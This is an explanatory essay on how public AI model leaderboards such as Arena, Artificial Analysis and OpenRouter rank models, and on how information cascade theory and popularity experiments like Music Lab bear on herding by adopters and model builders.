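# How Public Leaderboards for AI Models Create Herding in What Developers Adopt and Optimize

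## What AI leaderboards measure and who acts on them

An AI leaderboard is a public, regularly updated ranking of AI models by votes, test scores or usage. Most ranked models are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out longer tasks on a computer. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, the home page of a benchmarking firm, listed 644 models in September 2026. That is far too many for anyone to try, and a ranking narrows them to a handful worth considering.

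A ranking that everyone can see may make people act alike. A herd is a series of people who all make the same choice, for whatever reason. Herding can be harmless, because if one model really is the best for most jobs, most people should end up using it. It becomes a problem if the top model got there partly by luck and stays there because people copy each other, or if the companies that train models work on whatever the ranking counts and neglect the rest. How serious either problem is depends on what the rankings count, which may be blind votes, scores on a weighted set of tests, or usage.

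### Blind votes

The best-known leaderboard, Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company called LMArena in 2025, and took its current name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the official rankings. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but those votes don't count.

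Arena hides models' names from voters, so they can't favor a model for being ranked first unless they recognize its style. If Arena's rankings do cause herding, most of it has to happen later, among the people who read the leaderboard.

Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Every AI model gets a single number, its rating, and the gap between two ratings gives the predicted chance that one model beats the other. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess, where R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the formula is:

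$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and A's chance of winning is one half. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25, ten to that power is about 0.56, and A should win about 64% of votes. With a 400-point lead, A should win ten votes for every one it loses. A model that is 10 points ahead should win only about 51.4% of the time, and someone who tried both models for an afternoon would have almost no chance of noticing the difference.

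The software calculates the ratings from all the votes at once, by finding the numbers under which those votes would have been most likely. The Elo system in chess is closely related, but it adjusts ratings game by game, so the order of the games matters. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* gives the win probability as a logistic function of fitted strengths, without the chess scale. Multiplying those strengths by about 174 gives the familiar points. LMArena has published the code, which includes an extension for "style control" that estimates how much voters respond to an answer's style, such as its length, separately from which model wrote it.

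A single rating per model can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. It also combines votes from people who want different things. If people with legal questions prefer one model and people who want poems prefer another, the overall rating depends on how many of each vote that month. Arena partly addresses this with separate boards for text, web development, images and other uses, and with filters for expert and occupational rankings.

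In November 2025, Arena revised how it turns scores into ranks. Each model now gets a unique "raw rank", from sorting the scores, and a "rank spread", from the confidence intervals around them. The best rank in the spread is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above this model's lower end. Suppose three models score 1,500, 1,495 and 1,480, each give or take 6 points. The first two models' intervals overlap, so each has a spread of 1 to 2, while the third has a spread of 3 to 3. Under Arena's definition, the first two are tied, but the rank column still lists one first and the other second, and that raw rank is easier to quote in a headline than the spread.

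Arena lists a model only after it has received at least 1,000 votes, according to *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy since April 2026. The policy also lets companies test unreleased models under code names, including several versions at once. Arena shares those scores privately with the company, and a version tested this way without a published score is called a private variant. Pre-release testing is common. By April 2025, the site had evaluated over 400 public models and run over 300 pre-release tests. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, argues that private testing distorts the ranking in favor of a few large companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes this. Separately, work described in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following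 these tips* (2025) questioned how reliable Bradley–Terry ratings are when some models have many more votes than others.

### A weighted index of tests

Artificial Analysis runs each model through a set of tests, rather than asking the public, and averages the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version current in late November 2026 has nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category counts for 25% of the total, and each test for between 5% and 15%. AA-Briefcase, one of the most heavily weighted tests, gives a model simulated business projects that last several weeks and include thousands of source files, and requires it to produce finished documents. Other tests are more like exams, such as AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions.

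Most of the tests have a right answer or a program that checks the work. AA-Briefcase is more like Arena, with AI judges in place of the public. One panel of three models checks the documents against a list of criteria, and a different panel of three compares pairs of submissions for analysis and presentation. A single judge from the panel gives each verdict, and Artificial Analysis fits ratings to the results. To include the rating in the index, the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 points out of 100 to a model's score on that test and 0.75 of a point to its score on the index.

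The average hides a model's capability profile, meaning its relative strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka worked through the example of Mistral Large 4, a French model with an index score of 26.0. It scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in the general category, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. If knowledge work made up 40% of the index and the other three categories 20% each, the model would score about 29.0. If science made up 40% and the others 20% each, it would score about 23.4. Neither choice of weights is wrong, but a law firm and a physics laboratory should want different ones, and a single published ranking gives them the same.

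The index's contents also change often. The September 2026 version had ten tests. By late November, Artificial Analysis had dropped three, added two new ones and updated several others. Artificial Analysis (2026) said an earlier, smaller update was meant to keep the index useful to developers. Frequent changes make it harder for a company to prepare for particular tests, but companies can still mostly see the index's general direction because the list of tests and their weights are public.

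Safety is a small part of this list. A third of the AA-Omniscience score, or 5% of the index, depends on how rarely a model makes up answers. In AutomationBench-AA, worth another 5%, a model operates simulated business software and scores zero on a task if it breaks any condition it was supposed to leave intact. None of the nine tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

### Usage counts

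OpenRouter is a service that lets software send requests to many companies' models through a single interface. Its *LLM Rankings* orders the models by number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The company counts the tokens in prompts and answers over the last day, week or month, excluding requests that users keep private. In the ranking based on usage through September 6, 2026, a preview of Tencent's Hy4 was first with 14.7 trillion tokens, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with 12.9 trillion.

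Even a plain count involves choices. OpenRouter counts each version of a model separately, and two versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash held fourth and fifth place with 12.4 and 5.19 trillion tokens. Combined, they would have ranked first. Two of the top ten were free versions, which may be popular as much for their price as for their answers. Models that write longer answers also gain, because those answers use more tokens. OpenRouter warns that its figures measure adoption, not quality, and exclude everyone who buys directly from a model's maker. Hugging Face, where companies and researchers share models for download, provides a similar signal by showing a download count on each model's page.

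Usage rankings can reinforce themselves, unlike blind votes and test scores. If someone picks a model because it is popular, the tokens they use count toward the next ranking and make the model look more popular still. The usage count doesn't show whether a thousand people each tested the model or chose it from last week's list. This makes usage rankings awkward evidence on whether people herd, because the rankings may both reflect herding and add to it.

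### Two groups called developers

The word "developer" causes confusion in discussions of leaderboards because it refers to two groups that read the same tables for different reasons. OpenRouter advertises its rankings as a way to see which models "developers actually use", meaning people who write software on top of a model that someone else trained. SiliconANGLE (2026) used the word for companies such as OpenAI when it reported that Arena's paid service helps AI developers assess their models.

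An adopter is a person or firm that chooses an existing model to use or build on. Adopters want a model that does their job at a price they can afford. Besides consulting leaderboards, they can usually test a few candidates on their own work. The Artificial Analysis home page invites visitors to choose the best model for their use case, and offers both a general ranking and a tool for building a custom benchmark. An adopter who relies on a ranking and chooses badly mostly harms their own product, but many adopters making the same choice can determine which models survive.

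A model builder is a company or group that trains models and has them ranked. A builder can't avoid the ranking by running its own tests, because it depends on what customers and investors see. Its decisions also affect more people than an adopter's do, since a change in how it trains a model affects everyone who uses that model. Some firms are both adopters and builders. A company that downloads a free model, trains it further and submits the result to Arena is an adopter when it picks the model and a builder when it submits the result.

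The further training in that example is a form of post-training. A model first learns to predict text. In post-training, the builder then shows it examples of good answers, or rewards it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. This shapes the model's tone, the length of its answers, its readiness to refuse and much of its skill at particular tasks, so post-training is the natural stage for adjusting a model toward what a leaderboard measures. Arena supplies some of the material for this. It acknowledges in its policy that companies testing unreleased models there receive conversation data to help improve those models.

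Training models to score well on a leaderboard may improve the models or only their scores. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to become less useful as a measure once people aim at it. For example, voters may prefer longer answers because longer answers are usually more thorough. A developer that trains its model to write at length regardless may then win votes without making the answers more thorough. The strength of this effect depends on how closely the measure follows what people care about.

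### Who pays for Arena's evaluations

Voting on Arena is free, and the company earns its money from AI Evaluations, a paid service launched in September 2025. It gives companies detailed results on how their models perform with Arena's users, along with samples of the underlying feedback. Annualized sales, which project a short recent period over a whole year, reached $30 million by December. They passed $100 million in June 2026, as Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months*. He also reported more than 10 million visitors a month and more than 82 million votes in total. The income is less secure than subscriptions would be, because customers pay for what they use and the revenue is not recurring, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

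Arena's customers are model builders and other large companies. A press release from January 2026, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, listed OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that use its evaluations to improve their models. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion that month and at $3.1 billion in October, when it raised another $200 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The research firm Sacra estimates that Design Arena, a rival founded on a similar idea, reached $60 million in annualized revenue in July 2026, mostly from a few leading AI companies.

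Companies in Arena's ranking pay Arena. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't follow that a company can buy a place. Voters don't know whose answers they are judging, and outsiders can rerun the published code on the portion of the votes that Arena releases. Builders are paying for detailed knowledge of what voters like, which they can use to make a better product or only to get a higher rank. Arena's revenue figures show that builders consider voters' opinions worth paying for, but not how they use them.

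It is harder to say how much depends on the public rank itself. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows the field closely, wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that investors were judging billions of dollars' worth of investment by Arena's scores. Many people in the field would have agreed, but this is an observer's impression, and he did not measure how much money a higher rank brings in.

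### Two arguments about herding

The case that leaderboards cause harmful herding is really two arguments, one about adopters and one about model builders. The argument about adoption has four premises:

1. A model's rank changes how many adopters choose it, beyond what its quality, price and publicity would have done anyway.
2. Adopters who follow a ranking do less testing of their own, so that what they would have learned about the models never comes to light.
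3. The order at the top is partly arbitrary, because of chance, because of the choice of scoring method or because some companies get more attempts than others.
4. Early adoption persists. Adopters stay with a model after a better one for their purposes becomes available.

If all four conditions hold, a model that came first by accident gets locked in, keeping its position even though a better option exists. The argument fails if any one of them doesn't hold. For example, if adopters switch models every few months, an undeserved first place does them little harm, however many of them it misled.

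The argument about optimization has three premises:

1. A high rank pays model builders, in customers, investment or reputation.
2. Some of the traits that raise a rank are cheaper to improve than the real quality that the ranking is supposed to measure.
3. Builders aim at the same rankings, so they tend to shift their effort in the same direction.

These premises would imply that builders put more effort into the traits that rankings count and less into those they leave out, including safety. The argument holds even if adopters don't herd. Builders need only believe that a high rank benefits them, and they could keep believing it for some time after customers had stopped looking at the rankings.

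## Information cascades, and how following a ranking differs from one

The argument about adoption assumes that people who follow a ranking stop contributing what they know. Economists have shown how this can happen when people copy each other. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described information cascades, in which it is rational to ignore your private signal (what you know from your own testing or experience) because of what others have chosen. Banerjee (1992) independently reached much the same conclusion in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. In both models, people copy others because it is rational, not because they are lazy or want to fit in.

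Someone who picks the top model on Arena is usually relying on a published measurement rather than copying other adopters, so the theory of information cascades does not directly apply. Relying on a measurement can go wrong in different ways than copying others, and those failures need different remedies.

### The model, one adopter at a time

Suppose there are two AI models, A and B. One is better for everybody, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Adopters arrive one at a time and choose once. Each runs a private test that picks the better model with probability p > 1/2. Each can also see which models earlier adopters chose, but not their test results.

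The first adopter has only their own test, so they follow it. The second can work out the first adopter's test result from that choice. If the second adopter's own test agrees, they pick the same model. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out, and Bikhchandani and colleagues assume the second adopter tosses a coin.

If the first two adopters both choose A, the third knows that the first test favored A and that the second probably did too, although the second adopter may have tossed a coin. Together, these choices are stronger evidence than one test, so the third adopter should choose A even if their own test favors B. But then nobody can infer the third adopter's test result from their choice. The fourth adopter is therefore in the same position as the third, as is every later adopter, so two choices are enough to start a cascade.

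If the first two adopters chose different models, their tests must have disagreed. The third adopter can disregard both and start afresh.

It takes only a few steps to find how often a cascade settles on the better model. Say that A is better. The first two adopters both choose A if the first test is right and the second adopter either gets the right result or gets the wrong one and wins the coin toss. The chance of this is p × (p + (1 − p)/2), or p(p + 1)/2. The chance that they choose different models is p(1 − p), and in that case the process starts again. The chance of ending up in a correct cascade is therefore the chance that a pair agrees on A, divided by the chance that a pair agrees at all:

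$$P(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)/2}{1-p(1-p)} = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

If each test is right 70% of the time, the first two people to choose have a 59.5% chance of starting a correct cascade and a 19.5% chance of starting a wrong one. In the remaining 21% of cases they choose differently and no cascade starts. A cascade that does start is therefore correct 75.3% of the time (0.595 / 0.79). There is a 99% chance that one has started by the time six people have chosen.

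An adopter who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, and seeing all the earlier adopters' choices raises that by only about five percentage points, even for the millionth adopter. Seeing their test results would help far more. Three adopters who pooled their results and went with the majority would be right 78.4% of the time, which is already more often than the millionth adopter who sees only choices. Eleven would be right 92.2% of the time, and 101 would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

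The 75.3% figure assumes that adopters toss a coin when the evidence is tied. If they follow their own test instead, the second adopter's choice always reveals their result, and a cascade is right 84.5% of the time. That is still only slightly better than five people pooling their test results.

The outcome is path dependent, meaning it depends on the order of events. If the first four tests favor A, A, B and B, in that order, everyone chooses A, but if the same results arrive as B, B, A and A, everyone chooses B. In a more extreme example from Banerjee, people choosing between two restaurants initially think that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Of 100 diners, 99 have private signals favoring B, but the one whose signal favors A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels the first one's, leaving only A's slight initial advantage, so she goes to A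 too. Everyone else then does the same, even though the diners' combined information makes it practically certain that B is better.

The second diner did what was best for herself, but if she had gone to B, the third diner would have learned from her choice and gone to B as well. Banerjee calls this loss to later choosers a "herd externality". He points out that people who did not yet know their place in the line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice.

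### Why cascades break easily

A cascade gains no information as it continues, though it looks stronger the longer it lasts. In the example where each test is right 70% of the time, the odds that A is better are about 3 to 1 after the first two adopters choose it, and still about 3 to 1 after another 10,000 people follow them.

Suppose somebody then publishes one test that favors B and is no more accurate than the adopters' own. The odds in favor of A fall to about 1.3 to 1, so the next adopter whose own test also favors B should choose B. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 1992 paper shows that even a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private signal can be enough to break a cascade. They contrast this fragility with conformity that people enforce by punishing outsiders, which gets harder to dislodge as more people conform.

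Occasional public information therefore helps a lot once a cascade is under way. In the 1992 paper's example, private tests are right 75% of the time. Without public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. That figure rises to 86% if an average of one extra test result becomes public over those thousand choices, and to 98% with an average of ten. If independent results keep coming out, people eventually settle on the right choice.

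A leaderboard that publishes new results every week does not guarantee this outcome, because the results have to be independent and successive editions of a leaderboard are not. They use the same scoring method and mostly the same kind of voters or tests. If those voters overrate long answers in March, they will probably overrate them in April.

### When a public ranking lowers accuracy

Public information helps people who are already in a cascade, but it can do harm if it arrives before anyone has chosen.

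Suppose the same adopters, whose tests are right 70% of the time, all see a ranking that puts the better model first 72% of the time. If the first adopter's test disagrees with the ranking, they should follow the ranking, because it is right slightly more often. They choose the top model whatever their test shows, so later adopters can't learn the test result from that choice. The second adopter is therefore in the same position as the first, and so is everyone after them. They all choose the top model and are right 72% of the time, however many people have adopted before them. Without the ranking, later adopters would have been right 75.3% of the time.

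The ranking raises the first two adopters' chance of being right from 70% to 72%. The third adopter would have been right 74.2% of the time without the ranking, so they are worse off, as is everyone after them. It is still sensible for each of them to follow the ranking, because by then the earlier adopters' choices contain no information beyond it.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the three decades of research since the original papers, gives this result in general form. A public signal that is only slightly more accurate than private ones makes people ignore their own information sooner, and losing that information can outweigh the benefit of the signal. In the example, the ranking improves long-run accuracy only if it is right more than 75.3% of the time.

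A ranking that is less accurate than private tests has a different effect. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, studied it in the context of AI labels that warn social media users about false news. With a weak shared signal, the first adopter still follows their own test. If that test agrees with the ranking, a cascade starts on the top model. If the first two tests both disagree with the ranking, a cascade starts on the other model. If the first disagrees and the second agrees, they cancel out and the process begins again. Where r is the chance that the ranking is right and p is the accuracy of a private test, the long-run accuracy for r below p is:

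$$\frac{rp+(1-r)p^2}{1-p+p^2}$$

The table shows what happens for different rankings when private tests are right 70% of the time.

| How often the ranking is right | How often adopters are right in the long run |
|---|---|
| No ranking | 75.3% |
| 60% | 78.0% |
| 69% | 80.4% |
| 72% | 72.0% |
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 90% | 90.0% |

Improving the ranking from 69% to 72% lowers later adopters' accuracy by more than eight points. This happens because the first adopters stop using their own tests at 72%, so their choices no longer add information to what the ranking provides, as they do at 69%.

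I would not take the sharp drop literally. It occurs because every adopter in the example has an equally good test. Some real adopters test carefully and others barely test, so they would give up on their own results at different points and the decline would be gradual. People also don't weigh evidence as precisely as the model assumes. When Lu and colleagues fitted their model to data from an earlier experiment on judging news stories, the average participant gave the AI label less weight than their own impression, but the same weight as three to six other participants' judgments. A minority followed the label straight away.

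The numbers in the example are also invented. A leaderboard based on many thousands of votes may be much more reliable than an afternoon of testing, in which case following it makes everyone better off. In the theory, rankings within a certain range of reliability are good enough to make people stop using their own information but not good enough to replace it. In this example, that range is 70% to 75.3%, or 70% to 84.5% if adopters settle ties by following their own test.

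### Four reasons everyone might pick the same model

Suppose 80 of 100 new startups build their products on model A, which ranks first on a well-known leaderboard. This is herding by the broad definition, but it has at least four possible explanations, and the market share alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

The startups may be in a cascade, in which each saw that others had picked A and disregarded its own test results. This can happen only if they can see each other's choices. Otherwise, they would go back to relying on their tests.

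When 100 startups choose the same model, they may all have responded to the same leaderboard. In that case, each would have chosen the top model even if it had never heard of the other 99. Economists often call this a cascade too, because the startups are ignoring their private signals. The distinction is still worth keeping, because the evidence in a cascade is other people's choices, which become less informative with each person who copies. A leaderboard's blind votes keep coming in and remain just as informative however many startups follow the ranking. New adopters will also switch together when the leaderboard puts a different model first, whereas a cascade has no central point where someone can correct it.

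Developers may benefit directly from using what others use. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur analyzed technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all startups prefer model A and half prefer model B. A startup gets 10 units of value from the model it prefers and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter of the model it picks. The two groups arrive in random order. If B happens to get more than 20 adopters ahead, even startups that prefer A will choose B. A then never gets another adopter, and each new adopter of B strengthens the lock-in. In the working paper behind the article, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur assumes that everyone knows exactly what each technology is worth. This lock-in is therefore not a cascade, because nobody has private information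 to ignore, and publishing another test wouldn't change anyone's mind.

AI models may have some of these benefits. A popular model attracts tutorials, tested prompts and add-on software, and its maker can learn from how customers use it. But services such as OpenRouter make it easy to switch models, which should keep the advantage small for anyone whose product doesn't depend on one company's tools.

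Finally, A may be the best model, and the startups may have learned this from their own tests. If so, startups that never looked at a leaderboard should choose A about as often as those that did.

These explanations can combine. A model might get its first customers from a leaderboard, win more because others can see who already uses it, and keep them because of the software they have built around it. Researchers can isolate the effect of visible popularity by showing it to some people and hiding it from others, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts did with song downloads. This is much harder to do with firms choosing AI models.

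### How the type of leaderboard changes the risk

Usage counts are the closest match to the cascade model because they record what earlier adopters chose. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their 1992 paper that a cascade can start even when people see only a summary of earlier decisions, such as total sales. OpenRouter's token counts are a rough summary of this kind.

Token counts leave out rejections. As the 2021 review points out, it is easy to find out how many people bought a car, but not how many considered it and decided against it. The counts also measure tokens rather than adopters, so one company that processes millions of documents can outweigh thousands of small users. A weekly count does reflect whether people kept using a model, because someone who tries it and drops it stops adding tokens. The ranking therefore contains some information from experience, which the original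 theory leaves out. But the count can't distinguish satisfied customers from those who haven't got around to switching.

A low price can also start a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues' 2021 review describes Welch's model of a seller who has to set one price for all buyers. If buyers' private information is poor enough, the seller does best with a price so low that everybody buys regardless of what they know. This would be one reason to offer a new AI model free for a few weeks, since the early users would push it up the usage rankings. Later adopters might then mistake the effect of the price for a sign of quality.

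In a blind vote, voters can't copy each other or be swayed by the current ranking. Banerjee proposed a similar protection, which was to keep early choosers from seeing one another's decisions. Ordinary review sites don't have this protection. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (Krishnamurthy, Namvar Gharehshiran and Hamdi, 2014) gives the example of a diner who posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second diner reads it, visits the restaurant and also rates it poorly. The first diner takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another poor one, so one opinion has been counted three times.

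A blind-vote leaderboard is therefore closer to pooling private tests than to a cascade. If every vote were an independent test that identified the right model for an adopter 70% of the time, the thousand votes Arena requires before it lists a model would be more than enough to identify the right one. But votes can share the same error. If most voters overrate confident answers, a million more votes will measure that preference precisely without making the ranking better for an adopter who needs accurate answers. The accuracy of the ranking, r in the formula above, depends on how well voters' preferences match the adopter's needs.

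Indexes of test scores have the same strength and weakness. Wider use doesn't raise a model's exam score, but everyone who relies on the index shares any errors from its choice of tests and weights.

The greatest risk may come from combining the sources. Suppose an adopter sees that model A is first on Arena and also first in usage on OpenRouter. If OpenRouter's users chose A because of Arena, the usage count only reflects Arena's result, but the adopter could mistake it for independent confirmation.

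The resulting mistake can be very large. With a ranking that is right 72% of the time, the odds that the top model is better are about 2.6 to 1. If ten adopters follow the ranking, the odds don't change. But someone who thinks all ten relied on their own tests, each right 70% of the time, would put the odds at about 12,000 to 1. According to the 2021 review, people who double-count this way can become almost certain of a wrong answer, and more so as the herd grows. The claim that cascades break easily therefore depends on people realizing how little information there is in a crowd. Otherwise, a single contrary test won't change their minds.

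### How well the assumptions fit AI models

The 1992 model assumes that people choose once, learn nothing from using what they chose, all need the same thing and can test for free. None of these assumptions quite holds for developers choosing AI models. Most of the differences make a permanent wrong choice less likely, but the cost of testing makes it more likely.

Adopters can change their minds, and new models keep giving them reasons to. Huang (2022), in *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, shows that cascades can't last forever if the best option keeps changing, because old choices gradually stop being relevant. *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (2022) finds that even a tiny chance of change greatly limits how much people can usefully learn from watching others. The leading AI model may be only a few weeks old, so what was popular last spring is poor evidence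 of which model is best now.

Information cascades may make people switch too often rather than too rarely. In one example from the 1992 paper, there is a 5% chance that the better option changes after the first hundred people have chosen. Yet the crowd has at least a 9.35% chance of switching, because people know that the original cascade rested on very little information, so the mere possibility of a change makes them use their own information again. Under cascade theory, we should probably expect fads in AI model adoption more than lock-in.

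When adopters can choose when to act and lose little by waiting, they may all hold back to see what others do. In one model discussed in the 2021 review, everyone waits until the best-informed person acts and then immediately copies that person, so the whole herd depends on a single judgment. Some companies may similarly wait for a large, respected firm to choose an AI supplier and then copy its choice.

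Feedback from use helps to correct bad choices. A company whose chatbot keeps misleading customers will find out and may tell others. But it is much harder to notice that an adequate model is not the best one. The 2021 review illustrates this with two options, where the first can gain or lose 1 unit and the second can gain or lose 2. If the first turns out to yield a gain of 1, people may stay with it forever and never discover that the second would have yielded 2. I think settling for an adequate option is the more realistic danger with AI models, because the models near the top of a leaderboard are mostly good enough that customers have no obvious reason to look elsewhere.

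Cascades are weaker when adopters have different needs, because one firm's choice is less relevant to another. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues expected cascades to start later and less often when needs differ. They also warned that people may not know how much others' needs differ from their own. A small law firm might copy a choice that mostly reflects programmers' needs. That choice would be right for most adopters but wrong for the law firm, and improving the overall ranking would not help.

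Adopters can also use more than one model. A company can send 80% of its requests to A and 20% to B, and adjust the split as it learns more. In the theory, cascades happen because observers can't tell from a yes-or-no choice how confident someone is. If people can vary their choices by small amounts, and do so whenever their information changes, others can keep inferring what they know, and under fairly general conditions no cascade forms.

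### What happens when testing costs money

A serious test of an AI model takes staff time, realistic tasks, and someone to judge the answers. The conclusions of information cascade theory change if testing takes even a little time or effort.

Suppose there is no ranking in the two-model example and each adopter has to pay for a test. The first adopter pays and follows the result. The second sees that choice and considers paying too. If the new test agreed with the first, the second adopter would make the same choice. If it disagreed, the evidence would be tied, and copying the first adopter would still be as good as any other choice. The second adopter therefore has no reason to pay any amount for a test, and everyone after that reasons the same way. A million adopters end up relying on one test and are right 70% of the time, compared with 75.3% if testing were free.

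Cascades can lead to worse choices if people see others' choices imperfectly. Suppose everyone relies on the same secondhand report of what the first adopter chose, and the report is accurate 95% of the time. They would be right only 68% of the time, less often than if each had tested alone. They may still be content because they did not have to run a test.

A public ranking has a similar effect. Suppose the right model is worth $10,000 more to a company than the wrong one, and the ranking is right 72% of the time. A quick test that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the company would follow the ranking whatever the result. A thorough test that is right 90% of the time would raise the company's chance of choosing the right model by 18 points, so the test is worth up to $1,800. A hobbyist with $100 at stake should pay no more than $18 for it. Free-riding on leaderboards should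 therefore be most common among small adopters and for routine uses. Companies that spend heavily on AI have good reason to test for themselves. They also account for more of the tokens in usage rankings, so those rankings may be more informative than a count of adopters.

People who still test models themselves, out of caution or overconfidence, help those who choose later. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) explains that people who act on their own information reveal it to others, and that enough of them can prevent a wrong cascade from lasting. Others must be able to see what they did, so a bank that spends a month comparing models and never shares the result helps only itself, unless its choice appears in a usage count.

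Blind-vote leaderboards partly solve the free-rider problem, because visitors get free answers in return for their comparisons. The supply of votes doesn't depend on adopters doing their own testing, so the ranking can keep improving even if every adopter follows it. But visitors can only report which answer they liked. A company still has to find out at its own expense whether a model can handle its contracts or repair its software, and a good public ranking makes it less likely to try.

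## What experiments with visible popularity show

Cascade theory explains how people might copy each other into a bad choice, but not how often they do. Researchers can't measure this from market share alone, so they have run experiments in which they control who sees what is popular. Most of the evidence comes from songs, online comments, restaurant dishes and apps, so it applies to AI models only by analogy.

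### Eight separate music charts

The best-known of these experiments is Music Lab, a website that offered free songs by unknown bands. Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers and young adults, and reported the results in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Each visitor saw a menu of the same 48 songs and could listen to as many as they liked, rate them and download them.

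A fifth of the visitors went into an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero and nobody saw the counts from another world, so the researchers in effect ran the same market eight times. They measured each song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who couldn't copy anyone, by its downloads in the independent group.

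To measure how unequal success was, they used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song has them all. Where S is the number of songs and m_i is song i's share of downloads, the formula is:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|m_i - m_j|}{2S\sum_{k} m_k}$$

The researchers measured unpredictability by how much a song's share varied from one world to another. They averaged the difference between its shares across all 28 possible pairs of worlds, then averaged the result over all 48 songs. Some variation would occur by luck even without copying, so they repeatedly split the independent group into two random halves, each about the size of a world, and compared those in the same way.

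They did all this twice, with about 7,000 people each time. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, later reanalyzed the data and gave the results as numbers:

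| | Gini coefficient | Average difference in a song's share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no counts | 0.25 | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 1, counts in random order | 0.35 | 0.8 points |
| Experiment 2, no counts | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Experiment 2, counts in ranked order | 0.51 | 1.3 points |

The average song had a share of only 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 points is large, which means a song's success depended heavily on which world it was in. Salganik and colleagues found that quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

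The second experiment resembles a leaderboard more closely because it put the options in order. Visible counts raised unpredictability by about 60% in the first experiment and more than tripled it in the second. This comparison is less reliable than those within each experiment, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people between the two. Recruitment differed, with women making up about 36% of participants in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubted that this difference had much effect. The page layout also changed from a grid to a column.

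Popularity seems to have influenced what people tried more than what they liked. Krumme and colleagues separated the decision to play a song from the decision to download it after hearing it. Download counts and position on the page affected the first decision but not the second. The median visitor played only one song, so being near the top of the list was a big advantage.

If AI leaderboards work the same way, they would mainly affect which models a company shortlists. A company could judge every shortlisted model fairly and still miss the best one because it was ranked fifteenth and nobody tried it.

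### When the popularity is false

In Music Lab's ranked worlds, good songs often rose to the top, so following the chart wasn't necessarily a mistake. In a follow-up published in 2008, with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts tested a false chart. After an initial period with accurate counts, they reversed the chart in two worlds, giving the most popular song the lowest count, the least popular song the highest, and so on for the songs in between. Later visitors added their own downloads to the false counts.

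Most songs falsely shown as more popular gained downloads, and most falsely shown as less popular lost them. But the very best songs eventually recovered. Total downloads fell, probably because people spent their time on weaker songs and decided not to keep them.

The recovery was strongest where the difference in quality was greatest. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, compared the songs that had ranked first and last before the swap. Among the second half of visitors after the swap, the better song had 75 downloads to the other's 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other, even though visitors had to scroll to the bottom of the page to see it.

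Even a single vote can have a lasting effect. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) describe an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They gave some new comments one positive vote, others one negative vote, and left the rest alone. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. An added positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average.

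Planted negative votes had no such lasting effect. They attracted more negative votes but even more positive ones, from readers who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly. The net effect was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to the review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*.

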